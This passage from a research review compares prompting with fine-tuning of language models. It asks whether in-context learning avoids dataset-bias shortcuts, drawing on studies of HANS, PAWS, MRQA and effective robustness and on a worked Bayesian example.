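Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found evidence that prompting might avoid dataset bias. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations per dataset from a range of classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another corpus lowered it more,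 by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations seemed to help mostly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format them.

If labels mattered this little in general, biased demonstrations would hardly matter either. The overlap shortcut is a relationship between inputs and labels, and a model cannot learn it from a prompt if it mostly ignores which label goes with which input. But there were exceptions, such as GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news when the labels were random. Min and colleagues also point out that because in-context learning relies on what the model already knows, it may fail on tasks the model did not learn in pretraining.

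*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of how a model could identify the task. Predicting the next word of a document is easier if the model can tell what kind of document it is. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the same name-to-nationality pattern and continue with "Polish", although few real documents look like this prompt.

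In the theory, each document has a hidden "concept" that determines which words tend to follow which. Xie and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof requires the prompt's concept to appear in the pretraining data and to be distinct enough from the other concepts. They then trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. The models learned in context from prompts based on those five but failed on prompts based on new concepts.

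### A worked case with two rules

If the model is choosing among a limited set of rules, the theory comes down to two formulas:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_r p(y | x, r) p(r | D)

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) ∏_i p(y_i | x_i, r)

Here D is the set of demonstrations, x_i and y_i are the input and label of demonstration i, x is the new input, and y is a possible label for it. The prior p(r) is the probability of rule r before any demonstrations, which comes from earlier training. The first formula averages the rules' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable rules. The second makes a rule more probable when it fits the demonstrations' labels.

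Suppose there are only two rules for NLI, one based on meaning and one based on word overlap, and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. To allow for labeling errors, suppose each rule gives the label it implies a probability of 95% and the other label 5%. When both rules imply the same label for a demonstration, they give the observed label the same probability, so their relative odds do not change. If the prior odds are 9:1 in favor of meaning, they are still 9:1 after sixteen such demonstrations.

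A correctly labeled counterexample has a probability of 0.95 under the meaning rule and 0.05 under the overlap rule, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the meaning rule by 19. The table shows the results for two priors. The last column is the probability the model gives to the correct label of a new pair on which the overlap rule fails.

| Prior odds, meaning to overlap | Counterexamples among the demonstrations | Odds after the demonstrations | Probability of the correct label |
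|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 0 | 9:1 | 86% |
| 9:1 | 1 | 171:1 | 94% |
| 1:9 | 0 | 1:9 | 14% |
| 1:9 | 1 | about 2:1 | 66% |
| 1:9 | 2 | about 40:1 | 93% |

With no counterexamples, the same 16 demonstrations lead to 86% in one case and 14% in the other, so the prior determines what the model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. Random MNLI prompts are nearly always ambiguous in this way, since only about 1% to 3% of random 16-pair prompts would contain a counterexample with complete overlap.

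Schwartz and Stanovsky concede two limits, and in this account each affects a different part of the second formula. Correlations in the pretraining corpus affect the prior, and patterns in the demonstrations affect the product.

The formulas also suggest that having few examples does not in itself protect against dataset bias. The hypothetical dataset from the previous section has 300 counterexamples among 10,000 high-overlap pairs. A learner that followed the formulas would multiply the odds in favor of meaning by 19³⁰⁰ and abandon the overlap rule under almost any prior. A fine-tuned model may instead keep the overlap rule and memorize the exceptions. If the Bayesian account is right, the case for prompting depends on whether pretraining made the intended rule more probable than the shortcut.

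### Evidence that models also learn from the labels

In later experiments, models used the labels in a prompt more than Min and colleagues' results suggest. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct label. Random labels almost always lowered that probability when the model could do the task better than guessing. They suggest that Min and colleagues found little effect because they relied on accuracy, which is a less sensitive measure, used only 16 demonstrations, and tested mostly small models.

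They also tried a task that no model could have learned in pretraining. The model was given private messages between two of the researchers and had to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. Models can therefore learn a new relationship between inputs and labels from a prompt, and this result doesn't suggest that they can learn only the intended ones.

Model size affects how much language models learn from demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the demonstrations, so that positive film reviews were labeled negative and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the reversed labels. The original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about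 chance, and that of smaller models changed little. In terms of the formulas, the larger models gave more weight to the demonstrations relative to the prior. This could reduce or worsen dataset bias, since such a model should learn more from both counterexamples and misleading patterns.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, had the opposite effect, making models less likely to follow reversed labels. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on what it already associates with the labels.

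Some of these results conflict with the formulas. If every demonstration has a reversed label, each one should add evidence for the reversal, and enough of them should outweigh any prior. But Kossen and colleagues found that the models' confidence in the reversed labels leveled off well below their confidence in the normal ones. The product in the second formula also does not depend on the order of the demonstrations, yet when a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and reversed labels, the models tended to follow whichever kind came last.

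Another conflict concerns the martingale property. Roughly, if a Bayesian learner generates examples from its own predictions and adds them to the data, its predictions should not change on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year that found large language models violate this property.

A model can also generalize further than the theory allows. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to learn linear functions from examples in their input. Each function had a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training functions came from only part of the range of directions. When that part was small, the models did well only on directions inside it, but when it extended to about 120 degrees from a central direction, they did well on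 all directions. A strict Bayesian learner with the training functions as its prior could not do this, because it would give the missing directions a probability of zero. Learning linear functions is a much simpler problem than language, but the result makes it less safe to assume that models can only select rules that appeared in pretraining.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared prompted models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same demonstrations. Across six text-classification datasets and three language models, the two behaved similarly when the demonstrations were relevant to the new input. The language models behaved most like k-nearest neighbors, which gives an input the most common label among the most similar examples. When the demonstrations were less relevant, the language models did better than the classifiers, probably because they could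 use knowledge from pretraining.

This could weaken the argument for prompting. High-overlap pairs in MNLI are mostly entailments, so a nearest-neighbor method would tend to copy that label from the high-overlap pairs in the prompt to a new one. Pretraining might then protect least against dataset bias when the demonstrations look most like the input.

The formulas explain why different models can learn different rules from the same demonstrations, but they are at best an approximation, because the order of the examples affected the real models, which did not weight all the evidence equally.

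### What happens inside the model

Fixed weights could also help by preserving information that fine-tuning might discard. If a fine-tuned model keeps only what it needs to predict the training labels, it may lack the information it needs when the shortcut fails. Some evidence for this comes from activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing an input.

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting Llama 3 8B with fine-tuning it on the same examples in the same order. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labelled with a nonsense word, "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line the pair fell when plotted as a point. With up to 200 examples per label, prompting and fine-tuning led to similar accuracy on new pairs.

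By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label, while the prompted model's activations still varied with the numbers in the input. The collapse was milder with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

The prompted model was still biased, however. It did better when the dividing line ran along the diagonal, where the task is to tell which number is larger, and it tended to shift other lines toward the diagonal. The fine-tuned model had a weaker version of this bias. Confavreux and colleagues think the tendency probably comes from pretraining. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted model used their order as a shortcut, even though the labels were perfectly balanced. It ignored the numbers and gave every new input the label that came next in the sequence.

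*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast on more realistic questions, from the multiple-choice dataset MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The researchers grouped questions with similar activations and measured how well the groups matched the subjects, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, five demonstrations raised the match from below 0.27 to 0.82. Fine-tuning had its clearest effect in the later layers, where the activations grouped by answer letter.

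These findings fit the idea that fine-tuning ties a model's activations more closely to the labels. But neither study tested whether this causes the model to learn shortcuts. Confavreux and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their task had no built-in shortcut that failed on the test data.

### Fewer examples, fixed weights or a larger model

The argument for prompting combines three differences from fine-tuning. A prompted model usually sees fewer labeled examples, its weights do not change, and it is often much larger. Any of these differences could explain an advantage on a challenge set, and some comparisons in the table separate them better than others.

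| Comparison | Labeled examples | Weights | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-3 and fine-tuned models of about 350 million parameters | different | fixed or changed | different |
| RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning | different | fixed or changed | same |
| RoBERTa-large fine-tuned with and without a penalty for changing its weights | same | changed less or more | same |
| Llama 3 8B prompted and fine-tuned on the two-number task | same | fixed or changed | same |
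| 18 open models prompted and fine-tuned on artificial languages | same | fixed or changed | same |

The two RoBERTa comparisons come from Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They phrased each NLI pair as a sentence with a blank and read the label from whether the model preferred "yes", "maybe" or "no" there. They first tested RoBERTa-large this way with no labeled examples, then fine-tuned it on the same kind of prompt with 16 to 512 examples per label.

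As the number of examples grew, the model got better at MNLI but worse at HANS, where its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 54.8%. After fine-tuning on QQP, its F1 score on PAWS fell from 51.8 to 29.6. F1 combines how many of the paraphrases the model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Using few labeled examples therefore does not prevent shortcuts if the weights change. Changing the number of passes through the data gave similar results, so Utama and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the number of examples more than to the number of training steps.

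Fine-tuning on far more data can reverse the trend. Tu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of MNLI, scored 77.1% on HANS. Their setup differed in other ways, but a likely reason for the higher score is that the full dataset contains more counterexamples. At MNLI's rate, a sample of 512 pairs per label would contain only about three counterexamples with complete overlap. A few hundred examples may be a particularly bad amount for fine-tuning, because the model sees enough examples to learn the shortcut but too few counterexamples to unlearn it.

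To test whether the change in weights was to blame, Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained values:

L = α L_FT + (1 − α) (λ/2) Σ_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its pretrained value, λ sets the penalty's strength, and α balances the two terms. With 512 examples per label, the penalty raised HANS accuracy from 54.8% to 60.2% and the PAWS score from 29.6 to 37.1, and lowered MNLI accuracy by only 1.6 points. Since the data and the model were the same, this is good evidence that limiting changes to the weights helps. It is weaker evidence for few-shot prompting, because the unchanged model saw no demonstrations. That model also got only 51.1% on MNLI, so it avoided much of the shortcut but wasn't good at the task.

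Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on equal data. They invented languages with grammars that generate strings of symbols, and gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters up to 1,024 strings, either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested how well each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones, including strings with only a few errors. Fine-tuning did better on the language the examples came from. On related languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original.

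The Bayesian account can explain why prompting had no advantage here. The grammars were new to the models, so pretraining could not have given them a helpful prior for the right one. But Ghosh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning generalized better than prompting on MNLI, where knowledge of English should help a prompted model, so keeping the weights fixed does not by itself guarantee better generalization.

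In their experiments, larger models learned the languages better from a prompt, while models of all sizes did about equally well after fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar pattern using artificial text. Their 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted the text equally well, but the larger one scored 85% on in-context learning and the smaller one 81%. The margins of error were about 3 and 7 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

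Many earlier comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning gave one method an advantage. According to Ghosh and colleagues, some that favored fine-tuning used different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples, and some that favored prompting fine-tuned models for as little as one pass through the data. Doimo and colleagues describe a similar split in robustness research. Large prompted models can handle new kinds of text better than smaller fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuning can be more robust when the models are the same size and there is sufficient fine-tuning data.

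## Prompted and fine-tuned models compared where the shortcut fails

If fixed weights protect a model from dataset bias, a prompted model should beat a fine-tuned one on challenge sets, where the shortcut gives wrong answers. In 2022, Si and colleagues reported such a result for GPT-3. Other researchers then compared the two methods on the same model and found little or no advantage for prompting, although many of their prompted models barely worked.

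### GPT-3 on HANS and PAWS

Si and colleagues used code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 also known as Codex or GPT-3.5, because it was the most accurate in their preliminary tests. They prompted it with 16 demonstrations from MNLI or QQP and compared it with BERT-large and RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on the same datasets. The fine-tuned models' scores match those Tu and colleagues published. The table shows accuracy in percent and the generalisation gap in points.

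| Model | MNLI | HANS | Gap, MNLI to HANS | QQP | PAWS | Gap, QQP to PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 91.3 | 40.1 | 51.2 |

The HANS result is weaker than the gap makes it look. GPT-3 did worse than RoBERTa on both MNLI and HANS, and its gap is smaller only because it trailed by more on MNLI (11.5 points) than on HANS (1.8 points). The two datasets also have different chance levels. A model that picked among MNLI's three labels at random would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, if neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment. Its gap would be −17 points, which looks better than any in the table.

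The overall HANS score also hides large differences between the three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | GPT-3 accuracy where the shortcut is right | GPT-3 accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-3 seems not to have used the lexical overlap shortcut, since it did better on the pairs where that shortcut fails than on those where it works. The other two shortcuts still misled it. On pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept", it was wrong more than half the time.

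The demonstrations probably didn't teach GPT-3 the constituent shortcut. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts, only about 1 in 25 random 16-pair prompts would contain an MNLI pair of the relevant kind. Si and colleagues think the bias most likely came from pretraining, but they did not test this.

Small fine-tuned models can do far worse on the lexical overlap pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI got only 9.5% of the non-entailment pairs right, compared with 96.9% for GPT-3. The paper's own method, which searches for shortcuts and corrects for them during training, raised BERT-base's accuracy to 54.3%. Results varied between training runs, with a spread of about 10 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 19 for the paper's method. BERT-base's overall HANS score after ordinary fine-tuning was 52.4% in *UNMASK*, but Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from the same model,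 so prompting's apparent advantage also depends on which study's fine-tuned model it is compared with.

On PAWS, GPT-3's smaller gap reflects a real difference in accuracy. Its gap is 39.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's, and 34.2 of those points come from a higher PAWS score. But most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases. According to Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, a model that always answered "different" would get 71.8% on the Quora part of PAWS. GPT-3's 73.7% is barely higher. (Si and colleagues do not say which part they used, but their fine-tuned scores match Tu and colleagues' scores on the Quora part.)

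GPT-3 probably did not answer "different" every time, because that would have scored only about 63% on QQP, and GPT-3 scored 83.5%. It clearly avoided the fine-tuned models' mistake of calling most reordered questions paraphrases. It is harder to tell how well it used word order, because Si and colleagues do not report separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

They also varied the number of demonstrations and the version of GPT-3:

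| Model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion parameters) | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 |
| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion parameters) | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 |

The third row weakens the argument that fixed weights prevent dataset bias. Text-davinci-001 is about 500 times as large as RoBERTa-large and was prompted with only 16 examples, with its weights fixed, yet it scored barely higher on PAWS. Prompting a very large model was therefore not enough to do well on PAWS, and much of code-davinci-002's advantage must come from some other difference between it and text-davinci-001, most likely in their training.

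The first two rows use the same model weights and differ only in the number of demonstrations. With 12 more demonstrations from QQP, the model did better on QQP and worse on PAWS, as it would if it were picking up QQP's bias from the prompt. Si and colleagues also found that skewed demonstrations shifted the model's gender bias. But the QQP and PAWS result comes from a single comparison without margins of error.

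The main comparison does not isolate the cause of the small gap. Si and colleagues say they do not know whether the gap comes from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the model's architecture.

### New sources and edited text

Si and colleagues also tested domain shift, in which the task stays the same but the text comes from a new source. They used MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets in which each question is about a passage. Six are for training and six others, including some built from biomedical articles and school textbooks, are for testing. The prompt contained eight demonstrations from the training datasets.

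Two further tests used altered text. AdvGLUE contains GLUE examples with small changes meant to cause errors. In contrast sets, experts edit an example slightly so that its label changes. The next table splits GPT-3's advantage in the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores into two parts: how many points worse it was in-distribution and how many points better it was out-of-distribution. MRQA scores are F1, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, and the others are accuracy.

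| Test | RoBERTa, in → out | GPT-3, in → out | GPT-3's gap is smaller by | From lower score in-distribution | From higher score out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 9.7 | 11.5 | −1.8 |
| QQP → PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 39.7 | 5.5 | 34.2 |
| MRQA, new sources | 81.6 → 62.1 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| GLUE → AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 25.1 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
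| BoolQ → contrast set | 86.1 → 71.1 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 8.9 |

GPT-3 was more accurate out-of-distribution than the fine-tuned model in every row except HANS. The two models are especially easy to compare on the contrast set for IMDb film reviews, because BERT and GPT-3 were about equally accurate on the original reviews (93.8% and 94.1%). On the edited reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 84.2% and GPT-3's only to 93.6%.

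On the new sources in MRQA, demonstrations from the training datasets worked as well as demonstrations from the test sources, with both averaging 77.2. This fits the idea that demonstrations mainly show the model which task to do. If the model had been adapting closely to the kind of text in the prompt, demonstrations from the test sources should have worked better.

But GPT-3's 15-point lead on MRQA depends on the baseline. Si and colleagues also list published results for Google's T5, which was trained on only one of the six training datasets. Fine-tuned T5 scored 69.7 on the new sources. T5 scored 71.7 with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains only a short string of artificial input. GPT-3 scored 5.5 points higher than the prompt-tuned version.

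The two T5 results come close to isolating the effect of changing the model's weights, because both use the same model and labeled data. The difference is only two points, and nearly all of it comes from TextbookQA, a set of middle-school science questions. On the other five datasets, the two versions were about equal on average.

### Effective robustness

A fair measure of robustness has to compare models that do equally well on familiar, or in-distribution, data. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) used such a measure, called effective robustness, in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 question-answering datasets. The in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 included questions about news stories, Amazon reviews,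 Reddit posts and film plots.

Each model has an F1 score on SQuAD, S_in, and an average F1 score on the other datasets, S_out. Among fully fine-tuned models, S_out rises with S_in in a predictable way. If β(S_in) is the value of S_out that this trend predicts, effective robustness is

ρ = S_out − β(S_in)

The trend is roughly linear when both scores are on the logit scale, logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)), with s between 0 and 1. Fully fine-tuned models define the trend, so their effective robustness averages about zero.

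As a made-up example, suppose the trend predicts that a model scoring 80 on SQuAD will score 60 on the new datasets, and that one scoring 90 will score 70. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 68 on the new datasets has an effective robustness of 8 points. A fine-tuned model that scores 90 and 70 has an effective robustness of zero, even though it scores higher than the prompted model on the new datasets.

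Zero-shot and few-shot prompted models did much better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best fine-tuned model did about as well on those datasets as the best few-shot prompted model and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, so a developer choosing between the two would have had no reason to prefer the prompted one for accuracy.

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-type models on different numbers of SQuAD examples. Effective robustness fell as the number rose from 16 to 1,024. This experiment isolates the effect of the number of labeled examples, since each model stayed the same and its weights changed in every case. As the models improved on SQuAD, the trend predicted higher scores on the other datasets, and the actual scores did not keep up with the prediction. Effective robustness can fall in this way even if accuracy on those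 datasets does not.

Two other results make it harder to attribute fine-tuned models' lower robustness to weight changes in general. First, methods that train only a small number of weights, such as LoRA, were no more robust than full fine-tuning, although Utama and colleagues' penalty for changing the weights did help on HANS. Second, the form of fine-tuning mattered even with few examples. Models given a new output layer to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage followed the ordinary trend. Models fine-tuned to write out the answer as text were more robust, perhaps because this is closer to what they learned in pretraining and preserves more of their zero-shot ability.

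Prompting did not always improve robustness. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search results, most prompted models were less robust than fine-tuned ones. The exceptions were GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On a newer set of questions about Wikipedia, nearly all models did about as well as on SQuAD.

Awadalla and colleagues' evidence is broader than Si and colleagues' but less direct about shortcuts, because none of the 15 datasets was built to make a particular shortcut fail. A fine-tuned model might do badly on Amazon reviews because it relies on a shortcut or because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. The general comparison between prompting and fine-tuning also combines results from different models and different numbers of examples. Ghosh and colleagues add that Awadalla and colleagues may have put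 fine-tuning at a disadvantage by making only two to five passes through the data.

### The same model prompted and fine-tuned

Mosbach and colleagues argued that these comparisons were unfair to fine-tuning because the prompted models were much larger. They accepted Si and colleagues' conclusion for the models in that study, but not as a conclusion about the two methods. To separate the effect of the method from that of model size, they used seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same data.

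Each model received 16 examples, divided equally between the labels, either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning was prompt-based and lasted 40 passes over the examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with 10 different samples of examples and tried several prompt wordings. The examples came from MNLI, with the neutral pairs removed, or from RTE, an older NLI dataset with only two labels. The challenge set was the lexical overlap part of HANS, where guessing scores 50%.

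Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, so the researchers also had to decide which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, to test. They tried both the one that did best on in-distribution data and the one that did best on HANS. For each model size, the table shows how many percentage points higher the average HANS score was with fine-tuning than with prompting.

| Model size | RTE, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE, checkpoint chosen on HANS | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
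|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Prompting was never clearly better than fine-tuning at the same model size, but it can look more robust when the prompted model is larger. The difference in size explains why, with checkpoints chosen on in-distribution data, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one on HANS by 11 points with RTE examples and by 7 points with MNLI examples.

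For the largest model, the generalisation gap from MNLI to HANS is even smaller with fine-tuning than with prompting. When the researchers chose checkpoints using MNLI, the fine-tuned model averaged 6 points lower than the prompted model on MNLI and the same on HANS, so its gap was smaller only because it did worse on MNLI. In Si and colleagues' study, the same effect made prompted GPT-3 look better than the fine-tuned models.

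Mosbach and colleagues got similar results with Pythia, another family of open models. With examples from RTE and checkpoints chosen by RTE performance, fine-tuned Pythia models scored 0 to 8 points higher on HANS than prompted ones of the same size. Fine-tuning OPT with LoRA worked about as well as updating all the weights.

The study holds the model and the number of examples fixed, so it isolates the effect of weight updates better than the earlier studies do. It shows that fine-tuning a large model on a few examples does not by itself make the model fail where the shortcut fails. But three features of the design limit what we can conclude about the original argument.

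#### Choosing the checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS score uses labeled data from the test that is supposed to be out-of-distribution. It also helps fine-tuning much more than prompting, because fine-tuning produces many versions of a model to choose from, while prompting leaves the model unchanged. For the 30-billion-parameter model, selecting checkpoints this way accounts for all of fine-tuning's advantage, since fine-tuning and prompting were within 2 points of each other without it.

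Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that having so much challenge data for this purpose is unrealistic, so they tested whether fewer examples would do. For the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on 50 random HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set, so 50 were enough to find the good checkpoints. This makes the method practical if the developer already knows about the shortcut. But 50 is three times the number of examples in the main experiment, and a fair comparison would also let the prompted model use them, for instance to choose its demonstrations.

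The choice of checkpoint matters because a model's accuracy on HANS can change sharply during fine-tuning, as it did in some runs after about 75 training steps. At the last checkpoint, models fine-tuned on RTE often did well on HANS, while those fine-tuned on MNLI usually did badly.

#### Weak prompting results

Most of the smaller prompted models were close to chance on HANS. Fine-tuning's large advantages at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters therefore come mainly from comparing it with prompting that barely worked. When prompted with MNLI examples, only the largest model did well on HANS, and only for 4 of the 10 sets of demonstrations. It averaged 56.7%, with a best result of 72.3%.

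Mosbach and colleagues compared their results with the 75.3% that Si and colleagues' GPT-3 scored on HANS overall. But they tested only the lexical overlap part, where GPT-3 averaged 92.4%, so prompting can do far better than it did with their largest model. They expected the trends to continue in larger models but did not have the computing power to check.

The PAWS results are even less informative. Prompted with QQP examples, the largest OPT model averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS, worse than always answering "different". Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline on QQP. The study therefore does not show what explains GPT-3's largest advantage.

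#### Too few examples to teach the shortcut

Giving each method the same number of examples makes the comparison fair, but it also removes most of the dataset bias. A typical sample of 16 MNLI pairs contains no pair with complete word overlap, so a model has little opportunity to learn the overlap shortcut from it. The experiment therefore does not test Brown and colleagues' concern, which was about training on large, narrow datasets.

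Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples. With more examples, the smallest models improved on the original task but stayed poor on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both. This seems to conflict with Utama and colleagues' finding that more examples made RoBERTa-large worse on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues think the results differ because RoBERTa-large is small, with only about 350 million parameters. That is plausible given how their own small models behaved, but Utama and colleagues also used many more examples, up to 512 per label. A large model could improve up to 128 examples and get worse with more.

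The increase in HANS accuracy doesn't contradict Awadalla and colleagues either. With more examples, a model can become more accurate out-of-distribution and still improve less than its in-distribution score predicts.

### Later comparisons

Developers rarely limit fine-tuning to 16 examples if they have more. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labeled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to match a larger prompted one. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa and prompted larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on eight classification tasks.

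The small models often needed only about 100 examples, but the number varied widely by task. To match the best few-shot prompting, they needed about 50 for sorting encyclopedia entries into topics, 375 for judging whether two sentences are equivalent, 5,000 for BoolQ's yes/no questions, and 9,000 for one set of film reviews. Because results varied between runs, reliably matching the larger models often took about twice as many examples or more.

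Pecher and colleagues measured only in-distribution accuracy, so their results don't directly show whether the models rely on shortcuts. The results do suggest why a developer might fine-tune a small model on hundreds or thousands of examples. In that range, Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa-large got worse on HANS as its MNLI score rose. A small fine-tuned model could therefore match a prompted one on the ordinary test set and still be worse where the shortcut fails. Pecher and colleagues' comparison varies model size and the number of examples along with the method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any of them.

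Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which uses artificial languages, is the most tightly controlled. Each language's grammar has several levels of rules. At the lowest level, for example, one symbol becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and higher rules combine such pieces into long strings of digits.

A model's score is the probability that it ranks a random valid string ahead of a random string with one error, so guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning on 512 strings, all 18 models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in a prompt, the most that every model could fit, average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families. Prompted models were also more sensitive than fine-tuned ones to the symbols used in the strings. They did worst with tokens (the units of text a model reads) that had rarely appeared in pretraining, even when the grammar was the same.

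To test the methods out of distribution, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar's rules. Both methods did well only when one rule had changed. Fine-tuning had the larger generalisation gap because it did better on the original language, while the two methods did about equally well on the changed languages.

This experiment isolates weight updates, but it has no shortcut that works in training and fails in the test. The changed languages break rules that the original strings always followed, so even a perfect learner of the original grammar could not know the new rules. With HANS, by contrast, the correct rule stays the same, and the training data contains some counterexamples to the shortcut.

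Ghosh and colleagues also measured how similar the two methods were by comparing their losses on the same strings. With few examples, strings that had a high loss under one method tended to have a high loss under the other. This similarity decreased as the methods learned the language better. This may help explain why Mosbach and colleagues found so little difference with 16 examples, and it is a reason not to assume the difference would be as small with thousands.

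Fine-tuning's advantage on MNLI in the same paper was measured by training on some genres and testing on others, which is a weak test for dataset bias. Crowd workers wrote hypotheses the same way for every genre, so the overlap shortcut should work about equally well in all of them, and a model that relied on it could score well on both the training and test genres.

Ghosh and colleagues' criticism of how Mosbach and colleagues scored their models is less convincing for this kind of task. The criticism is that losses and accuracies are not comparable between prompted and fine-tuned models, and that researchers should check whether a model prefers correct strings to incorrect ones. But Mosbach and colleagues already counted an answer as correct when the model gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, which is nearly the same test when there are two labels.

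Some comparisons with matched data favor fine-tuning, but Lampinen and colleagues found that in-context learning can generalize more flexibly when the material consists of invented facts and rules. Which method generalizes better may therefore depend on what the model has to learn.

None of these same-model studies settles the question for frontier models. Mosbach and colleagues went up to 30 billion parameters, and Ghosh and colleagues up to 13 billion, using models without instruction tuning. Outsiders can fine-tune some commercial models through their developers' services but may not know exactly what those services do, which is why Mosbach and colleagues decided against fine-tuning GPT-3.

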